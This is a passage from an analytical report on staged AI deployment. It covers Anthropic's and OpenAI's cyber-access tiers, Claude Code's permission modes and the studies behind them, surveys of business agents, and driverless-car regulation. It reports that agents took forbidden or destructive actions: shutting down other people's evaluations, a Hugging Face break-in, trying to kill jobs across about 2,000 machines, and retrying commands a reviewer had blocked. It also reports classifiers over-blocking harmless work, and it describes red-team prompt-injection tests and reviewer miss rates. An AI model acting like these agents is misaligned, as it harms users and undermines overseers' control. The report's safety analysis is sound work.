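The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which is good evidence that the model helps defenders. But it is weak evidence that the next 150 organizations can keep their access out of the wrong hands, so Anthropic has to rely on its security requirements to ensure that they do.

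At the time of the expansion, Anthropic said it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough to offer such hacking abilities to everyone. A week later, it released one new model in two forms, Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for the public. The two have identical weights, but classifiers check Fable 5's work. Requests that look like hacking go to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the public got the new model's general abilities with roughly the old model's hacking abilities.

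A laboratory can easily move the boundary between stages because it can change the classifiers without retraining the model. But the boundary is only as good as the classifiers. Anthropic judged Fable 5's hacking safeguards extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break. By September, Fable 5.1 would look for flaws in source code for any user, but its classifiers still blocked some harmless work as a precaution.

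OpenAI relies more on checking who the user is. It launched its program in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), reasoning that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from either a defender or an attacker. In May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels.

| Level | Who gets it | What the model will do |
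|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General work, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Most defensive work, such as analyzing malicious software and checking that a repair works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small preview group, with stronger verification | Specialized work, such as authorized attacks that test a system's defenses |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model at the top level, mainly to refuse less, so moving up to that level changes a member's permissions far more than the model's ability. Members at that level must also protect their accounts against phishing, because anyone who stole an account would gain its permissions.

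The step between access levels became very large with Astra. OpenAI reports that, with standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involve building a working demonstration of a flaw, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. On authorized attack exercises, its score rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, it completed only 3.5% of tasks in a separate set of less restricted hacking requests. For the work Daybreak Blue does cover, however, the change is hardly gradual, and preventing misuse depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI has verified the right people.

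### Misuse and the model's own conduct

Checking users protects against people who want to do harm, but not against an agent that does harm while working for an honest user. OpenAI treats these as two separate risks. The Hugging Face break-in is an example of the second, because nobody at OpenAI wanted it to happen.

Refusals, classifiers, identity checks and account bans mainly limit misuse. Alignment evaluations, the restricted period of internal use, isolated test systems and the monitor that can stop a task limit the model's own misconduct. Safeguards against misuse can also block the model's misconduct when it involves hacking. Anthropic found that Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth. The classifiers would probably not have stopped Mythos Preview from shutting down other people's evaluations, because that looks like ordinary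 computer administration.

The distinction between the risk of misuse and the risk from the model's own conduct matters most for trusted users. A hospital that joins a program like Glasswing gets a model that refuses less, because the hospital is considered honest. But the hospital's honesty does not make the model more careful. That second risk may even be higher there, since the hospital will use the model on important systems.

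Anthropic urged its Glasswing partners not to use Mythos Preview where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. OpenAI keeps its monitoring on for verified users. Both precautions are sensible, because an identity check justifies relaxing only the limits on misuse.

### Who controls the gates

Most leading laboratories have published policies on when a model needs stronger protection. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that become good enough at AI research. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 calls for withholding a model at its "high" risk level and stopping development at its "critical" level. The accounts of Mythos Preview and Astra are more useful than such policies for judging how a gate works, because they describe what happened when a particular model reached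 one rather than what a company intends to do.

The published threshold slowed Astra's development and led to safeguards for internal use. But it determined only that Astra needed strong safeguards, not whether the ones it had were good enough. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on that question and the company's leaders made the decision. They used an internal report, and the public has seen a summary of it.

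OpenAI also promises not to accept a further decline in how well it can monitor its models "beyond a limit", unless it finds new ways to show that they are aligned. Because it has not said what the limit is, it can set one after seeing the next model's results, which makes the promise hard to break.

A company's judgment can also lead it to restrict a model more than its rules require. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, though it states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, did not require this. The drawback is that a company can lift a voluntary restriction without breaking any commitment.

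Companies can also change the commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their abilities exceeded its ability to control them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, the same month it first let staff use Mythos Preview. According to Axios, Anthropic argues in the revised policy that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections.

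The argument has some force, because a pause by the most careful laboratory would not stop the others and might leave them to set the standards. But every laboratory can say the same about its rivals, and if they all do, none of their gates will hold when keeping them closed is hardest. The argument is also much weaker for short delays. OpenAI's two-week pause in training and Astra's later release did not obviously let a less careful laboratory take the lead.

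Revenue, like competition, gives a laboratory a reason to widen access sooner. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of cyber defense as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI also decides when more customers are ready for Astra's hacking abilities, and it earns more by deciding sooner, much as the shop's owner saves on wages by promoting the refund agent.

Governments have begun to control access to new models, but their role is not yet settled. In June, the US government issued an export-control directive ordering the suspension of access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* dates the suspension to June 12, three days after the date on the models' system card. The order shows that a government can cut off access that a company has granted, but export controls are a crude way to judge whether a model is ready for use. In August, OpenAI voluntarily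 told the White House about Astra's delay, while officials were still working out how they would evaluate models before release.

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

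The auditors' access will limit what they can find out. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and declined to draw strong conclusions. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. An auditor with that access could check whether a laboratory ran the tests it described and whether its monitoring covered the work it was supposed to cover. Under either arrangement, outsiders can only report what they find, and the company still decides whether to release the model.

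## Coding agents: from approving each action to automated review

After a laboratory releases a model, its users must still decide what it may do without asking them. This decision matters a great deal for coding agents because they can run almost any command on a programmer's computer. Between March and September 2026, Anthropic moved Claude Code from asking the user before most actions to having a second model review them. It also published its evidence for the change, so Claude Code is a good case for testing whether a stage with less human approval is less safe.

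### Six permission modes

A permission mode sets which actions Claude Code can take without asking. Anthropic's documentation describes six.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files and runs commands that change nothing | The user approves or rejects each one |
| Accept edits | Also edits, moves and deletes files in the project folder | The user approves or rejects each one |
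| Plan | Reads, explores and writes a plan | Edits wait until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Reads files and edits the project | A second model reviews them |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval or has it in advance | The software refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few, such as deleting critical folders, still bring a prompt or a refusal |

These modes resemble the stages of a graduated deployment, except that the agent doesn't need a good record to move from one to the next. A user can switch from manual to auto mode with a couple of keystrokes on the first day. Anthropic sets the default mode for new sessions, and a change to that default applies to everyone who hasn't chosen a mode, regardless of how the agent has performed in their own projects.

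In auto mode, an action goes through these steps:

1. The user's own rules come first. A rule can allow a particular command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. Most reading and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, because programmers can inspect and reverse the edits later.
3. The second model, called the classifier, reviews nearly everything else before it happens, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and requests to websites.
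4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets the approval prompts back. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this stops the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision, and keeps out instructions an attacker has planted in a file or web page. But the classifier sometimes lacks context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a specific job number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

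A classifier is a weaker limit than the cap in the shop's payment service, because it relies on a language model's judgment. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier will block the agent from uploading code, but Claude Code can drop that instruction when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends that users who need a guarantee add a rule forbidding the command.

Returning to manual approval also works only if someone is there to approve. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit on blocked actions. By November, the agent kept working after reaching the limit, although it still couldn't take the blocked actions. An overeager agent therefore has more chances to find a route that the classifier allows.

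### From preview to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code on March 24, 2026, as a research preview for Team plan customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It advised them to use the mode in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage. Pro plan customers got access in the week of May 18 (*Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*). In the first week of June, customers using Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services became able to turn it on. All users could choose it from July 10, and by August it was the default for Anthropic's own staff.

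On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*. Anthropic left it optional for larger businesses at first so that their administrators could review it. On September 28, Anthropic made auto mode the default on every plan and cloud provider for people working in a terminal or VS Code, a popular code editor. Administrators can turn it off, and organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in manual mode.

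Anthropic reversed one of these expansions. On September 29, it began launching some unattended runs in auto mode, and on October 16 it returned them to manual mode, in which the software blocks any action that needs approval and wasn't approved in advance. Anthropic gave no reason in its changelog, but the reversal was sensible because nobody is present in those runs to take over when the classifier keeps blocking the agent.

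On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before making the same change for them. But the figures it had published in August all came from Claude Code. A classifier's record on shell commands is weak evidence of how well it will judge an email to a customer, so the October expansion needed separate evidence.

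### What the testers caught

Anthropic's argument for auto mode begins with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they approve one request after another. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

Many users had also stopped seeing the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node program. Such programs can do almost anything, so users with these broad rules had given up much of the protection of manual mode while still appearing to use it.

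To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. Its published totals imply the following breakdown.

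| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode's classifier stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, only six more commands than the classifier alone.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop could also come from testers who click through prompts quickly, because they reach a fiftieth prompt more often.

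The gap between people and the classifier is too large to dismiss, but it would probably be a different size in ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. A programmer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which ought to have made them more careful than usual, and the planted commands were blatant.

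Real mistakes are often less obvious, and the classifier does worse on them. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 overeager actions from its employees' real sessions, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

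Anthropic had accepted some of these misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. The classifier first runs a quick check that leans toward blocking, then a slower check on whatever the first one flagged. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding the second check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

The tester study didn't count wrongful blocks, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Counting blocks in live use doesn't show that the reviewer is working either. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer is working. But if the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, a session with 25 actions has almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Gusto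 would have to read a sample of the blocks to estimate how many prevented harm.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that allow this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 means damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at or above that grade that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

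These sessions involved real work, unlike those in the tester study. But flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and the gap could appear even if auto mode prevented nothing. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, 63 sessions in each caused serious unrequested harm, and the safety system flagged all of them. If it also flagged 937 harmless manual sessions, 6.3% of flagged manual sessions would be harmful. If it flagged 2,562 harmless auto mode sessions, perhaps because they run longer and include more suspicious-looking activity, the share would be 2.4%. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report harmful sessions as a share of all sessions in each mode.

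Users also choose different modes for different work. Anthropic had warned in March that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. People who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work in manual mode, where the agent had more opportunities to damage a live database. Users who chose auto mode before it became the default may have differed in other ways too, such as how well they wrote instructions.

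A fairer test would assign the mode at random, at least for work where either mode is acceptable. Anthropic could have done this in August by changing the default for a random half of eligible users first and comparing serious harm across all sessions in the two groups. Some users would have switched back, but comparing everyone by their assigned default would still have removed most of the bias.

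Anthropic also describes harm that auto mode prevented when its own staff used it. In one long session, Claude tried to stop processes across jobs running on about 2,000 machines and queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of chips. The classifier blocked the commands before they ran. This shows that the danger is real, but examples of blocked commands don't show how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

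### Outside attacks and OpenAI's Codex

Anthropic chose most of the measures in its own comparison, so the outside tests are useful. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting.

Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the unseen attacks are better evidence, because Anthropic could have adjusted the classifier to catch each of the others individually. Neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary use,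 since Apollo designed the attacks to get through.

Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar arrangement. In its Auto-review mode, an automatic reviewer checks the agent's actions, while Full Access lets the agent act without that check. Trajectory Labs made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, hiding instructions in material the agents would read. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data.

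| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |

The Codex row is stronger evidence for automatic review than the Claude row. Moving from Full Access to Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70%, which is a good reason for anyone running Codex with full access to switch. Claude models resisted almost every attack without a reviewer, so auto mode had very few left to stop. The zero success rate is also less precise than it would be with 720 independent attempts per model, because repeated attempts at one scenario may nearly always end the same way. If we count only the 72 scenarios, the upper bound on the success rate is about 4%.

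The comparison is less reliable as a ranking of the two products. Anthropic paid for it, and both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, which lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published the results. The tests also involved outside attackers, and a reviewer that stops a hijacked agent may be worse at stopping an overeager one.

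Both reviewers also depend on how the agent responds to a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes retried commands that OpenAI's reviewer had blocked, while GPT-6 Astra never did in the same test. Anthropic instructs the agent in Claude Code to find a safer path and not to work around the block. For a time, Anthropic also told the agent that a denial covers the outcome and not only the exact command, but withdrew that wording on October 7.

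### Comparing the supervisors

How much harm gets through a stage depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous and how often its supervisor misses it. In the tester study, people missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11%. At those rates, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as one supervised by people for the same number to get through.

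Auto mode increases the opportunities for harm. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it complete about 25% more proposed code changes, and the mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask questions. Some of those questions might have prevented a mistake that no reviewer would recognize. Still, a 25% increase is much smaller than an eightfold one, so auto mode is very probably safer for someone who reviews as the testers did.

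Auto mode can be less safe for a careful reviewer. If a programmer catches 95% of the agent's overeager actions and the classifier catches 83%, as it did in March, switching to auto mode would let through more than three times as many. Anthropic acknowledged this when it launched the feature, calling it "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. It later claimed that auto mode matched or beat manual review, but that claim applies to typical users.

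So a stage with more human approval isn't always safer than one with less. An owner who assumes it is may keep an agent in manual mode for months and gain little protection. The gate between two stages should therefore require measuring what share of the same planted errors each stage's supervision catches.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The advice is sound, because even a small miss rate is too high when one mistake could take down a company's service. But it relies on attention that most of the testers failed to give. Fewer prompts may help, although the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

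Claude Code's handling of blocked actions is more promising. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from releasing software to live systems. To clear a dangerous action, the user's message must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as which branch of the code the agent will overwrite. A general "go ahead" isn't enough. Someone who has to type out these details is more likely to notice a mistake than someone who presses a key, though Anthropic hasn't published a test of this.

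The shop could try something similar before raising its refund limit. It could give its clerks and an automatic reviewer the same 100 planted bad refunds, along with several hundred good ones to count false alarms. If the reviewer did better on small claims, it could take those over, and the clerks could focus on the large ones. The clerks would type the amount and reason for each large refund before the payment went through.

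## Business agents and driverless cars

Most businesses publish far less about their agents than Anthropic has about Claude Code, so outsiders depend heavily on surveys. Driverless cars are much better documented in public. California requires their developers to apply for permission at each stage, federal rules require them to report crashes, and one company has had its permits suspended.

### What businesses allow

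*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. The survey asked whether organizations let agents change live systems based on automated tests, without human approval. Among respondents whose organizations deploy agents, 32% already allowed this for certain low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were building systems to allow it within a year. The combined share fell from 75% in July to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

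A swing that large in one month is somewhat suspect. The August survey had only 140 respondents, all volunteers, and the July survey polled a different group. About 118 of the 140 worked at organizations that deploy agents, and even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine points.

The figure also fell among respondents with the final say on buying AI, from 88% to 61%, so the larger share of these buyers in August doesn't explain the drop. The two groups probably differed in other ways, because reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools nearly doubled in the same month, from 31% to 59%, and companies seldom adopt new tools that fast. In June, about two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were working toward them, according to Machine Learning Times. The surveys are reasonable evidence that companies disagree about automated gates, but weak evidence of a trend.

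The August survey also found that 61% of respondents whose organizations test before deployment knew of at least one agent or other AI feature that had passed and then failed customers in the previous year. The share of approved agents that fail could be much lower. If a company releases ten systems, and each has a 9% chance of passing its tests and then failing a customer, the company has a 61% chance of at least one such failure.

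Companies with a clean record may have one because they have released less. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, on the July survey, found that trust in automated tests had risen mainly among companies that hadn't yet had a failure of this kind. But its headline finding was that companies that had already had such a failure were the most likely to be removing people from the process. Both findings could be true if the heaviest users of agents have more failures and also give their agents more authority.

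An older survey suggests that many companies limit the work they give agents. Fortune (2025) reports that, of 603 business and technology leaders surveyed in July 2025, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised uses or work outside the core business. AWS and the automation company Workato, which both sell tools for agents, sponsored the research.

Surveys can't show how a particular agent earned its authority, and descriptions of named deployments often don't either. For example, Singapore's guidance gives the share of IT requests that the automation company Dayos lets its agent close alone. To judge whether the agent should have that authority, an outsider would also need to know how many requests it closes wrongly and how many mistakes would lead Dayos to let it close fewer alone.

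The account of GovTech's coding agents lists problems found in the first phase, but gives no score the agents had to reach before the second. Cutbacks can also go unexplained, as when Anthropic took some unattended Claude Code runs out of auto mode without giving a reason.

### A written authorization for each agent

The World Economic Forum wrote its 2026 guide with the consulting firm Capgemini to make such decisions more explicit. The guide proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a document that records what an agent may do in one workflow. The same agent needs a second profile if the company uses it for a different job. The profile has seven sections, shown here with invented entries for the refund agent.

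| Section | What it records | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and scope | The agent's job, its limits and a named owner | Settles refund claims and never closes accounts |
| Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, data and countries involved | Reads orders and claims from US customers |
| Authority and consequential events | Which actions are allowed, conditional or prohibited | Pays up to $20 alone, and needs a clerk's approval above that |
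| Controls and enforcement | How software enforces those limits | A cap in the payment service and a tested emergency stop |
| Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The results needed for release and for more authority | 299 correct refunds, with none paid to the wrong person |
| Monitoring, incidents and change log | What happens in live use, and every material change | A weekly sample of refunds and a record of prompt changes |
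| Sign-offs and re-authorization | Who approved the agent and when they must look again | Two named people, with a review every three months |

The company fills in the profile over three phases. It first designs the deployment and decides what evidence it will require. It then builds the controls, tests the agent in a sandbox and prepares the staff who will supervise it. Once the agent is live, the company monitors it and updates the profile. Each phase ends in a gate, and a team that doesn't meet its requirements repeats the earlier steps. Giving the agent more authority requires new evidence and new approvals.

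The draft needs approval from both the deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results, and a risk owner, who accepts the risk. This is better than the shop's arrangement, where the person who saves on wages also decides whether to promote the agent.

The guide covers some costs and gaps that other designs leave out. It suggests spending limits, because an agent that keeps calling a model in a loop can run up a large bill. Agents that employees build for themselves need a profile once they connect to company systems or start working across teams. When a company retires an agent, it has to revoke the agent's credentials and reassign its work. The guide also warns that many of a company's agents may share one model, so a single flaw in that model could affect all of them at once, however carefully the company authorized each one.

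Each company sets its own thresholds, so a shop could complete all seven sections and require only ten correct refunds before a promotion. The guide draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners, but it doesn't compare companies that use the profile with companies that don't. The profile's main benefit is probably that somebody has to write down the threshold and sign it before seeing the results.

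Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the government counterpart, gives companies the advice described earlier on ranking actions by harm, enforcing limits in software and watching for careless approvals. The World Economic Forum notes that the framework also sets different expectations for different settings, particularly where no single organization controls the agents' identities, permissions and oversight, as when a shop's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent. The framework is guidance, so a company doesn't need a permit from Singapore's regulator to move its agent to the next stage.

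### The cost of waiting

All of this takes time, and waiting can do harm too. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the US policy research organization RAND, makes that argument for driverless cars. RAND researchers modeled 500 futures. In one, consumers could buy driverless cars from 2020, when the cars were only 10% safer than the average driver, and the cars improved to about 90% safer by 2035. In that future, driverless cars saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators held the cars back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, and the cars saved 580,000 lives.

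Introducing driverless cars earlier saved more lives in the long run in every future the researchers modeled, partly because they assumed that cars improve faster when they drive more. That assumption is less certain for the shop's agent, because paying more refunds won't make it better at them unless someone uses the records to improve it.

The researchers themselves counter the argument by saying that people tolerate mistakes by machines less than mistakes by humans. A backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, which might lead to more deaths than a delay would. They suggest introducing the cars when their safety is somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver's and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that one of the researchers, Nidhi Kalra, was married to the president of a driverless-vehicle company, and states that this did not influence the work.

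The argument also depends on the regulator knowing that the cars are safer. Suppose the shop's clerks get 2% of 600 monthly claims wrong, and its agent would get 1% wrong. Each month of delay leads to six avoidable errors. But if the owner has misjudged the agent and it gets 5% wrong, promoting it adds 18 errors a month until someone notices. A cautious promotion with a low limit and frequent checks makes sense in both cases, because it brings some of the benefit early and limits the harm from a misjudgment.

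### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) makes developers of driverless cars pass through three stages: testing with a safety driver who can take over, testing with nobody at the wheel, and commercial deployment. Under rules the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, a developer must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each of the first two stages, or 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

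Driving 50,000 miles provides little evidence of how often a vehicle will crash. American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A driver who crashed ten times as often would still have about a 39% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash. The mileage rule ensures that a developer has some experience of real roads, but the safety case has to provide most of the evidence.

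The new rules also give the DMV more ways to restrict a company. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, its speed, the areas it serves and the weather it drives in, without having to take all of the company's cars off the road. Companies must report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, as well as more types of collision. Police can formally notify a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. When emergency officials close an area, the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

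The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also regulates robotaxi companies, and the DMV's new rules leave its requirements unchanged, according to the law firm Covington (2026). In August, the CPUC approved an expansion by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, across the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and two other metropolitan areas, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles* (2026) reports.

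Waymo also expands in smaller steps of its own. On September 2, it began gradually admitting people who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its service to 14 cities (Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Six weeks later, anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could hail a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Within a week in late October, Waymo added a total of nearly 250 square miles across five areas, including San Diego (Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, a record for the state, but its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

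### Why nobody can test-drive to a proof

Deaths per mile are so rare that a developer can't show a low death rate before release. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. The calculation uses the earlier rule for clean trials, solved for the number of miles instead of the failure rate.

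A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. One death along the way would raise that distance to about 435 million miles, and proving a stronger claim would take even longer.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
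| The cars' true rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The last two rows use 95% confidence, and the last also gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

These figures weaken the case for early release. RAND's more favorable scenario began with cars 10% safer than the average driver. By the formula used in the table's last row, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator who wanted to release cars at that point could not tell from road deaths that the cars had reached it.

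### What developers use instead

Kalra and Paddock recommended simulations, tests of particular situations, pilot projects, and regulations that change as evidence arrives. Waymo uses several of these in its safety case. The company says it lists the ways its cars could cause harm, sets acceptance criteria, and evaluates each new version of the software and hardware against them before release. Its account does not include the thresholds for passing.

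Simulation can test how a driverless car would handle crashes that are too rare to wait for. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like replaying old refund claims, this method tests only situations already in the record, so it can't include new kinds of crashes that only driverless cars would have.

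Waymo then uses its crash record on real roads to check whether the process is working, comparing its cars with average human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
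| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The published figures imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance, the reduction is at least about 85%. The count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the crash data come from reports that NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, requires every such company to file. Anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis.

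The comparison has limits. Waymo adjusts for human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but this correction is uncertain. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a Waymo that is safer than average may not be safer than a careful driver. The comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, so it omits any harm caused when a Waymo blocks an ambulance. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. These limits don't seem large enough to explain the whole 82% gap in injuries.

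Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but it doesn't settle how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone. RAND's calculation also assumes one unchanging system, while Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software. Serious injuries are a sensible substitute for deaths because they are more common, but they would understate the danger if the cars had few injuries and an unusually high share of them were fatal.

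### What the record says about the next city

The 271.3 million miles were driven in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, but Waymo now operates in many other areas. Waymo reports that the data include no appreciable snowfall, so they provide almost no evidence of how its cars will handle a winter in Denver. The data also exclude freeways, where Waymo had too few miles for a comparison.

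Even a perfect safety record in one city can be weak evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, with about a 15% chance of having none. The Atlanta result looks convincing mainly because it agrees with the results from other cities.

The best reason to trust Waymo's expansion is that injury crashes were at least 65% less common than for human drivers in all five areas, even though the areas differ in their streets and traffic. Adding a sixth warm city is therefore a modest step, but driving in snow or on freeways is a larger one that needs separate evidence. The shop could judge its agent the same way. Success with kettles, shoes and furniture is some evidence that the agent will handle lamps well, but not that it will recognize a forged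 bank letter.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had already reached California's last stage. On October 2, 2023, one of its driverless cars was involved in a collision that seriously injured a pedestrian at a San Francisco intersection (KQED). The car dragged the pedestrian, a hit-and-run victim, 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

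Cruise met DMV officials the day after the crash. According to the California DMV's suspension order, Cruise failed to disclose that the car had tried to pull over, a maneuver that increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. A car should normally pull over after a crash, but doing so is dangerous when someone is underneath. A company could drive millions of miles without testing that situation.

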